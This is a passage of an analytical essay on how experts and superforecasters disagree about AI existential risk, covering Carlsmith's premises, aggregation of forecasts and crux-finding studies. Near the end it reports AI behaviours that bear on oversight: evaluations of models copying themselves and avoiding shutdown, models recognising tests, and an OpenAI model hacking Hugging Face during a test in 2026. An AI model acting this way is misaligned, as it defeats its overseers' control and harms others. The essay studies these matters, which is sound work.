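Two other reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the total risk at 0.00002% and 65%. Yet they gave similar probabilities that APS systems would be feasible (75% and 77%), and both gave 98% to the premise that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. They differed most on whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.1% and 75%) and on whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to disempowerment (0.5% and 95%). Debating when powerful AI will arrive would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

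### The superforecasters' review

The largest set of answers to Carlsmith's questions comes from superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have them review the report. It worked in three stages:

1. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions alone and wrote reviews. A public spreadsheet labels ten of them "AI experts" and eleven "non-experts".
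2. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Others joined at this stage.
3. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last update, and took the median of everyone's final forecast.

The published medians reflect what these people thought in May 2023, and the AI systems of the following three years may have changed their minds. Carlsmith's own figures in the comparison date from 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

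| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| They cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
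| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Multiplying the probabilities for the first three gives 42% using the superforecasters' medians and 21% using Carlsmith's figures. Including the fourth premise brings the products to 10% and 14%, so they roughly agreed about how likely a trillion-dollar AI disaster was. But Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that such a disaster would grow until humanity permanently lost control, while the superforecasters gave 5%.

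### Dividing up the gap

The last column of the table measures how much each premise contributes to the difference between the two products. Carlsmith's product is about 24.6 times the superforecasters'. That factor is itself a product of six ratios, one for each premise, and logarithms turn it into a sum. If c is Carlsmith's credence in a premise, s is the superforecasters' median, and C and S are the two products, then

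share of the gap = ln(c/s) / ln(C/S)

For disempowerment, c/s is 0.40/0.05, or 8. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08 and the logarithm of 24.6 is 3.20, so the share is 65%. By the same calculation, the damage premise accounts for 30% and the final premise for 27%. These three shares add up to 122% because the first three premises have a combined share of −22%.

In percentage points, a premise's share of the gap depends on whose estimates the calculation starts from. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment and kept his other figures, his total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%, closing 91% of the gap. If the superforecasters adopted his 40% and kept their other figures, their total would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%, closing only 30%. With logarithms, the share is 65% in both directions.

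The calculation fails if anyone answers zero, as one superforecaster did on disempowerment in 2022, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also measures how much a disagreement matters to the conclusion, not how large the disagreement is. On incentives, Carlsmith's doubt was twice the superforecasters' (20% against 10%), yet the premise has the smallest share in the table. The credences themselves are a better guide than the shares to whether people agree about incentives.

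### Medians and products

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%. That is about five times the product of their medians. Nobody has to have made a mistake for this to happen, since the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. Take three invented forecasters:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
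| Forecaster 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The product of the two medians is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, but the median of the three products is 0.18. If forecaster 3 instead gives 0.9 to both premises, both medians rise to 0.9 and their product to 0.81, while the median of the products stays at 0.18. The product of medians can therefore be much too low or much too high. It is sure to equal the median of the products only if the forecasters rank in the same order on every premise, so that the same person is always in the middle.

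The superforecasters' answers show errors in both directions. In May 2023 the product of the medians was lower than the median direct answer. In September 2022 it was higher, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. Multiplying out each of the 20 complete sets of answers from 2022 separately gives a median product of only 0.14%.

A second cause is that some forecasters gave an overall risk that did not match the product of their answers to the premises. One of the "AI experts" put the overall risk at 15%, although the six answers multiply to 0.4%. Another put it at 5%, although the answers multiply to 0.007%. This second forecaster gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, all close to the overall 5%. These look like probabilities of the events themselves, given without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, they are far too low as conditional probabilities, and they pull down the group's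 medians for the later premises. Readers can't check this, because the forecaster declined to make the review public.

Others may have deliberately given a direct estimate that differed from their product. The survey asked them whether the two differed, and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy, the concern that people who multiply many stages tend to set the conditional probabilities too low. The public spreadsheet gives individual answers only for 2022, so it can't show how much each cause contributed to the fivefold difference in May 2023.

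The shares in the earlier table therefore explain the 25-fold gap between the two products. Carlsmith and the superforecasters reported totals of 5% and 1%, which is only a fivefold gap. A fair summary would use the 1% to show what the superforecasters believed about the conclusion, and the medians to show which premises they differed from Carlsmith on.

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They had given APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, so the two forecasts are technically compatible, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would destroy humanity or drastically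 curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after the review. The written arguments he had read so far had not persuaded him. He was unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers without arguments he found convincing, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He was even less inclined to defer on the final premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics. His estimate also already took into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

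The last reason is sound, but as Carlsmith pointed out, it can't justify ignoring the result completely. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, low numbers have to reduce it. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 75% chance that the forecasters' estimate will be lower than his. If a higher estimate would raise his to 13%, a lower one has to reduce it to 9%, because 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 9 = 10. The result he expected moves him by one point, a third as much as the surprising one would have. Carlsmith had not written down a forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected the lower numbers.

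His first reason is more open to dispute. Two people can accept the same considerations but weigh them differently, and Carlsmith suspected that much of the disagreement was of this kind. He also thought good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations. If so, their written arguments will look familiar and unimpressive even when their forecasts are better than his. Someone in his position could learn more from how well they weigh evidence on similar questions whose answers are now known, although there are few such questions about disempowerment.

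### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

Readers often want a table like this boiled down to a sentence about what most experts think. This is harder than it sounds, as the following three experts show:

| | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

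Two out of three experts accept A, two out of three accept B, and two out of three reject the conclusion that both are true. Each expert is consistent, but the majority view is contradictory. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The court's verdict depends on whether the judges vote on the two issues separately or directly on liability.

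List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose that a procedure turns the judgments of several people into one collective set of judgments, and that it meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of individually consistent views.
- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It decides each claim only from people's judgments on that claim, by the same rule for every claim.

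No such procedure can guarantee a collective view that is complete, is consistent and includes everything that logically follows from it. Other theorems soon superseded this one (Mongin, 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*), but it covers the case that matters here.

A group that needs a verdict has to disregard one of its majority votes. It can derive the conclusion from its votes on the premises, which makes the defendant liable, or give priority to its vote on the conclusion, which lets the defendant go free. The group avoids this problem if its members can stand in a row so that, for every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every claim, and because that person's views are consistent, the majority's are too. The medians of the three forecasters would have multiplied correctly for much the same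 reason.

Unlike a court, a survey doesn't have to reach a verdict, so its organisers can report all the counts. The superforecasters' answers from 2022 show why they should. Of the 21 forecasters, 14 gave more than 50% to the feasibility of APS systems, 17 to the incentives to build them, and 11 to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise had a majority, but only six forecasters gave more than 50% to all three.

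The counts for single premises put a lower limit on how many people accept the whole set. If there are k premises, the share that accepts all of them is at least the sum of the k shares minus (k − 1). For those three premises the limit is zero, so the majorities alone don't rule out that nobody accepted all three. Even if 90% of experts accept each of six premises, as few as 40% may accept all six. A report may therefore state that most experts accept A and that most accept B, with both figures, but it may state that most accept both only if someone has counted them from the individual answers.

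If accepting a claim means giving it a probability above 50%, an expert can accept every premise and still consistently reject the conclusion. For example, someone who gives A a probability of 0.7, and B a probability of 0.7 given A, accepts both premises but gives their conjunction a probability of 0.49. List and Pettit avoid this complication by treating judgments as all or nothing. When judgments are probabilities, readers can infer very little from "most experts accept the premises of the argument for catastrophe" about how probable those experts think a catastrophe is.

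### Shared concern and different pathways

So far the disagreement has been about the conclusion, with agreement on some of the premises underneath it. The reverse also happens. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 prominent researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. These people had mostly chosen to work on the risk, so they shared a concern about it. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. It offered five scenarios and an "other" option:

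- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans.
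- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

Respondents had quite different worries, even though the median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5% (the median for "other" was 20%). 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the five, while every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more. The similar medians therefore don't mean that the typical researcher thought the five about equally likely.

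Clarke and colleagues also calculated how far the answers were from the mean. The distance was 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 if the researchers surveyed had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, so they were well short of complete polarisation. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

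The first three scenarios all involve AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%, but the medians for the three scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, so adding medians is as unreliable as multiplying them. Many of the researchers thought unintended goals were a large part of the danger, but they disagreed about what the disaster would look like.

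One reader of the survey argued that because the medians were so close, work on cooperation between countries must be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke replied that the answers were too uncertain to support that conclusion, that the scenarios overlapped, and that better cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

The survey is from 2020, before the current generation of AI systems, and 69% of respondents said they had already become less confident in the first scenario since entering the field, so it can't show which scenario safety researchers fear most today.

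### What to publish

Averages and medians are a poor substitute for the individual answers. When 18 superforecasters estimated the overall risk in September 2022, the median was 0.3% and the mean was 2.6%, and three people accounted for about 73% of the mean. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions of the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates says that means mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He estimated the risk at 1.6% but preferred readers to look at a chart of the whole distribution.

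A distribution can also show that a group has no typical view. Twenty of the superforecasters gave a number for the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Nine answered 95% or more and seven answered 20% or less. The median was 76.5%, between the two clusters. Few answers fell in that range, so the median could move a long way if a few people joined the panel or switched clusters, and by May 2023 it was 40%.

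Splitting the answers by group partly explains the clusters. The next table gives the 2022 medians, leaving out the few answers that were not numbers.

| Premise | "AI experts" | "Non-experts" |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 75% | 60% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 89.5% | 82% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 65% | 40% |
| They cause over $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | 40% |
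| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 13.5% | 15% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |

The "AI experts" were more worried about the first three premises and much less worried about the premise about damage. The two groups gave almost the same answer on disempowerment, the premise on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith. On the final premise, they were 76.5 points apart. With ten or eleven people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed some of these medians considerably, but the gap on the final premise is large enough to justify asking each group how it understood that premise.

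Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions about publishing disagreement. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a study of genetically modified crops in which the researchers mostly reported the mean, lowest and highest answers. They later published separate results because they considered the disagreement among the experts one of their most important findings. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river restoration, suggests that large differences may reflect different schools of thought. It recommends running the analysis separately on each set of judgments to see whether the decision changes. For AI risk, that would mean calculating one total from the answers of people who expect governments to respond well to a disaster and another from those who don't.

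The most useful format is a table with one row per person and one column per premise. Separate histograms for each premise show the spread of answers, but a reader can't use them to count how many people accept every premise, or to find someone whose overall estimate contradicts their answers on the premises. The table doesn't need names. Good Judgment identifies its forecasters by number, which lets them answer freely while a reader can still follow each of them across the premises.

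The experts' written reasons should be published beside their numbers, with their permission. Carlsmith found that one forecaster in the original data had 0.01% for several questions. After reading the review, he replaced the figures with "no answer" in one case and "less than 0.5%" in another. Another forecaster had given two answers to every question, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them so that they would not distort the median. Publishing both answers would show readers how much this forecaster's credences depended on the definition, which the average hides.

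## Finding near-term evidence that would change minds

Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report differed most on whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow until humanity lost control for good. Nobody would learn the answer until it was too late to use it, so both sides could look for an earlier event that would change somebody's estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been looking for near-term events that would change minds about AI risk since its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the main risks to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. In two later projects, the institute's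 researchers tried to find out which observations might change people's minds when arguments had not.

### From a disputed premise to a question with an answer

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed an hour-long interview for finding such observations. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. Anyone can use a version of their procedure:

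1. Ask the expert for a probability of the final outcome, U. In their study, U was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and a world population below 5,000 counted as extinction.
2. Ask for events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and that would change this probability a lot. Each should have at least a 10% chance of happening, since dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen are of little use.
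3. Let the expert choose the best event, C, and describe it in more detail.
4. Write C as a question with a date, a threshold and a named source or panel that will decide the answer.
5. Look for ways in which the answer could be "yes" although nothing important had happened, or "no" although it had.
6. Ask people on both sides for the probability of C, and for the probability of U if C happens.

The probability of U if C does not happen follows from the other answers:

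P(U given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)] / [1 − P(C)]

This also catches inconsistent answers. Someone who gives C a 50% chance, and U a 30% chance if C happens, can't put U below 15% overall, because the formula would then give a negative probability.

Writing the question is the hard part. One expert proposed an event in which developers build AI that meets Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. The researchers turned this into the question of whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed, with a panel to decide if he was unavailable. The answer will be easy to check, but forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as AI progress.

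Another question, about AI systems that take away people's rights by administrative means, is closer to the event itself. Meeting any one of its several thresholds is enough. For example, AI systems in some country might prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.

A poor threshold can make an important idea look irrelevant. In the institute's other project, both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered to the risk. Yet the median person on each side would not have changed their estimate if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another complained that everything depended on who judged them.

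Forecasters also need to know what they are supposed to hold constant. If the United States passed strict AI regulations, the regulations might make a disaster less likely, but they might also be a sign that AI had already frightened legislators. So a forecaster can say that the risk would be higher if the regulations passed without thinking that they are harmful. An interviewer who wants to know whether the regulations would help has to ask that separately.

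### What an answer is worth to one person

The institute measures how useful a question is by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their credence in U. The calculation starts from a way of scoring forecasts. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. If someone's credence in U moves from q to p after they learn something, their expected improvement in log score, judged by the new credence, is

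KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if p equals q and grows as they move apart. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

The most useful question imaginable would reveal whether U itself will happen. Its value is

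Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Dividing the VOI by this maximum gives the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove. The next table shows an invented example that uses base-10 logarithms, as the institute does.

| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 50% | 10% |
| P(U) now | 20% | 0.12% |
| P(U) if C happens | 26% | 1% |
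| P(U) if C does not happen | 14% | 0.022% |
| KL if C happens | 0.0046 | 0.0054 |
| KL if C does not happen | 0.0053 | 0.00026 |
| VOI | 0.0049 | 0.00078 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.217 | 0.0040 |
| Share of maximum | 2.3% | 19% |

The concerned expert's VOI is more than six times the sceptic's. But the sceptic was nearly certain to begin with, so C would remove about a fifth of the sceptic's uncertainty and only about a fortieth of the expert's. This share of the maximum VOI is usually the better guide to what would change someone's mind, because VOI alone makes almost every question look useless to a confident person.

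Both measures depend heavily on P(C). If the sceptic gave C a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, and would still move to 1% if it happened, C would remove only about 0.1% of the sceptic's uncertainty. The institute calls events like this "red flags". A government might still want to watch for them because they would be important if they occurred, but they are unlikely to help people resolve a disagreement by 2030.

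### What an answer is worth to two people who disagree

Evidence can teach two people something without bringing them together. The institute therefore also calculates a question's value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. It measures the disagreement between credences a and b as

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This simplifies to (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b), where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). The value of discrimination is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement to be expected once the answer is known:

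VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if C does not happen]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, found by multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability. In the example, the expert's odds are 1 and the sceptic's are 1/9, so the compromise odds are 1/3 and p is 25%.

| | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the credences | D |
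|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 19.9 | 167 to 1 | 0.461 |
| If C happens | 25.0 | 26 to 1 | 0.385 |
| If C does not happen | 14.0 | 630 to 1 | 0.400 |

The expected disagreement is 0.25 × 0.385 + 0.75 × 0.400, or 0.397. The VOD is therefore 0.064, about 14% of the current disagreement. The institute would call C a convergent crux because its VOD is positive, and a divergent crux if its VOD were negative.

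Yet if C happens, the gap between the two widens from 20 percentage points to 25, because the expert's estimate rises by 6 points and the sceptic's by less than 1. This still counts as convergence under the formula because the sceptic's estimate has risen eightfold, which greatly reduces the ratio between the two estimates. A government comparing the expected number of deaths under each estimate should look at the gap in points, whereas someone who wants to know whether the sceptic is taking the danger more seriously should look at the ratio. Readers of a study that reports only the VOD can't tell that the gap in points has widened.

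Neither person believes the compromise probability of 25%. Using the expert's probabilities, the expected gap once the answer is known is 19.5 points, only slightly smaller than today's. Using the sceptic's, it is 15.1 points. The two would therefore disagree about how much the answer will narrow the gap.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes adversarial collaboration as a way to resolve scientific conflicts by having the two sides design a study together to test their competing predictions. The institute adapted this method to a dispute where a decisive experiment may never be possible, so the participants had to look for early indicators instead.

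In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, and the team also looked for reputable AI safety researchers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

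Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could state the other's main arguments well. For example, sceptics could make the case for instrumental convergence, and concerned participants could explain why killing every last human would be hard.

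The final outcome this time was existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release.

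This is moderate evidence against the idea that sceptics disagree only because they haven't heard the arguments. It is stronger than Field's comparison between people who did and didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety, because these sceptics spent weeks on the subject and their views changed little. But the researchers had chosen people who already disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

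### The cruxes they found

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone gave quick forecasts on the 33 most promising and spent about an hour on each of another four. The table shows a selection, with each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
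|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
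| The median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

Different evidence would change each side's mind. A solution to the alignment problem would almost end the concerned group's worries but leave the median sceptic's estimate at 0.1%. Many sceptics thought extinction was unlikely mainly because it is hard to kill everyone, and progress on alignment doesn't affect that. They were more interested in the development of lethal technologies and in real cases of AI systems seeking power.

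The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting the quick and longer versions of the question together.

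Rosenberg and colleagues describe one typical pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.20% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19 points. Using a compromise probability of 22% that evaluators would find the abilities, the researchers expected the result to remove 5.35% of the disagreement. They convert this to 1.2 percentage points, but the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two gaps in points, weighted by probability, gives a reduction of about 1.0.

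Almost all the expected agreement therefore comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing is found. Blake's estimate would hardly change either way. Some other sceptics would change theirs much more, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. Concerned participants disagreed on whether the finding would raise or lower their estimates. One would raise his by 10 points because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Another would be a bit less worried, since a finding by 2030 would show that people were testing AI systems well enough to catch the problem.

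Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether its own peers would change their minds. That is sensible, since people whose judgment you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But it is an unsatisfactory crux because it doesn't show what they learned. If every superforecaster waits for the others to change their forecasts, the median could stay the same while the evidence builds up.

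Some cruxes also come out as divergent more because of the formula than because of the evidence. The most divergent crux in the study was the one about the five alignment researchers. In the median pair, a concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30%, and would move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance, and with that probability the expected gap stays at 30 points. The gap grows only because Claire gave the halving a 1% chance, which lowers the compromise probability to about 5% and gives more weight to the outcome that raises Riley's estimate. The divergence in the VOD therefore reflects the participants' disagreement about how five people will behave, rather than an effect of the evidence.

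### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of a wider set of disasters in the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe and lasting fall in human well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

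Concerned participants and sceptics disagreed mainly about what happens between the arrival of powerful AI and a catastrophe. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still need people long after machines could do most of the thinking.

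The groups' median probabilities that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100 were still 32% and 1%, so their disagreement isn't just about whether a few people would survive. The disagreement shows where to look for better cruxes. More evidence that powerful AI is possible this century would only confirm what both groups already believe. Evidence about how quickly cognitive ability turns into control over factories, weapons and institutions would bear on the question where their views differ by centuries.

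The researchers suspect that the disagreement also has causes outside AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and were readier to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that they trust theory simply because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. Repeating the exercise on a dispute in which the optimists predict the break with history would help show whether these are general habits of mind or specific to AI.

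### Do expert interviews produce better questions?

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether their interviews could produce better questions than those forecasters already discuss. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, offering $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers then chose a small set for forecasts of about 20 minutes each. For comparison, they took ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

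Among questions with a deadline of 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with deadlines from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The interview questions were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but they would still have removed little uncertainty. The best interview question for 2030, about AI systems restricting people's votes, movement or property, would have removed 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average. The best popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027, would have removed 0.28%. Popular questions are also an easy standard to beat, since people mostly choose them because they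 are interesting in themselves, not as signs of something else.

With only eight raters, one person can account for most of a question's average, and one very favourable rating did raise the average for the best 2030 question. Every question also had at least one rater who would have learned little or nothing from its answer.

All eight raters were sceptics who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent. The nine-fold result shows what would inform people who put the risk at about 0.25% on average. In a separate survey, 11 concerned experts, who put the risk at about 17% on average, rated some of the same questions. Both groups ranked the question about votes, movement and property first among those for 2030. The experts' second choice was a question about AI systems making purchases autonomously. The researchers had picked it at random from the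 bottom half of their quick first screening, which suggests that the screening discarded some good questions.

Because the method is expensive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models or paid volunteers for some of the work. They also regret not asking the experts during the interviews how likely each event was. Without those estimates, nobody can calculate the value of information, and the interviewer can't tell a good crux from a red flag.

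### What has happened to the testable premises

AI has progressed faster than both sides expected. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that one of its systems had reached the gold-medal score. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account from You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

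That poor score probably reflects one mistake repeated several times, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have been wrong about most benchmarks. The mistake is also more relevant to the premise that AI will become highly capable than to the later premises, which the superforecasters doubted much more when they reviewed Carlsmith's report.

Sceptics had said in advance that such results wouldn't change their minds. In 2023 the two groups gave similar chances, 65% and 70%, that by 2030 AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would have been the same whether or not this happened. Faster economic growth in the United States wouldn't have been more useful for changing minds, partly because participants didn't think that 4% a year would be very surprising. A sceptic can therefore be badly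 wrong about benchmarks and still put the risk at 0.1% without being inconsistent. This is harder if the low estimate depends on timing. Some sceptics argued that dangerous AI would come eventually but not by 2100, and anyone who relied on that argument and whose Olympiad forecast was wrong by ten years has a reason to reconsider it.

Evidence on dangerous capabilities is less clear. At the end of 2025, the METR question still seemed likely to resolve "no", judging by the *International AI Safety Report*'s account of loss of control. But models' growing ability to tell tests from real use weakens this crux, because the researchers expected most of the agreement to come from a negative result. If Yael suspects that a system behaved well only because it recognised the test, she has much less reason to lower her estimate from 22.9% to 19.4%.

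The hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in July 2026 is the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics had asked for, though it doesn't clearly settle any of their questions. Breaking into another company's systems doesn't show that a model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, so it can't resolve the METR question. The hack comes closer to resolving another crux from 2023, which was whether by 2030 developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, built at a cost of at least $10 million, after it had sought power at least once. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. A judge would have to decide whether hacking during a test is power-seeking, and whether containing a system after an incident amounts to disabling it. The rules for a similar question from the interviews list hacking as power-seeking behaviour,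 which would answer the first question but leave open whether containment counts as disabling.

Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw a related difficulty, that people may picture different events when they answer the same question. Asked about an AI system resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only technically counts. Their conditional probabilities then refer to different events, and when something does happen, each can say it wasn't what he had in mind. LeCun's response to the hacking incidents fits this pattern, as he blamed leaky sandboxes and remained unconcerned about extinction. A conditional forecast published in advance would let readers check whether he had updated his view as he said he would.

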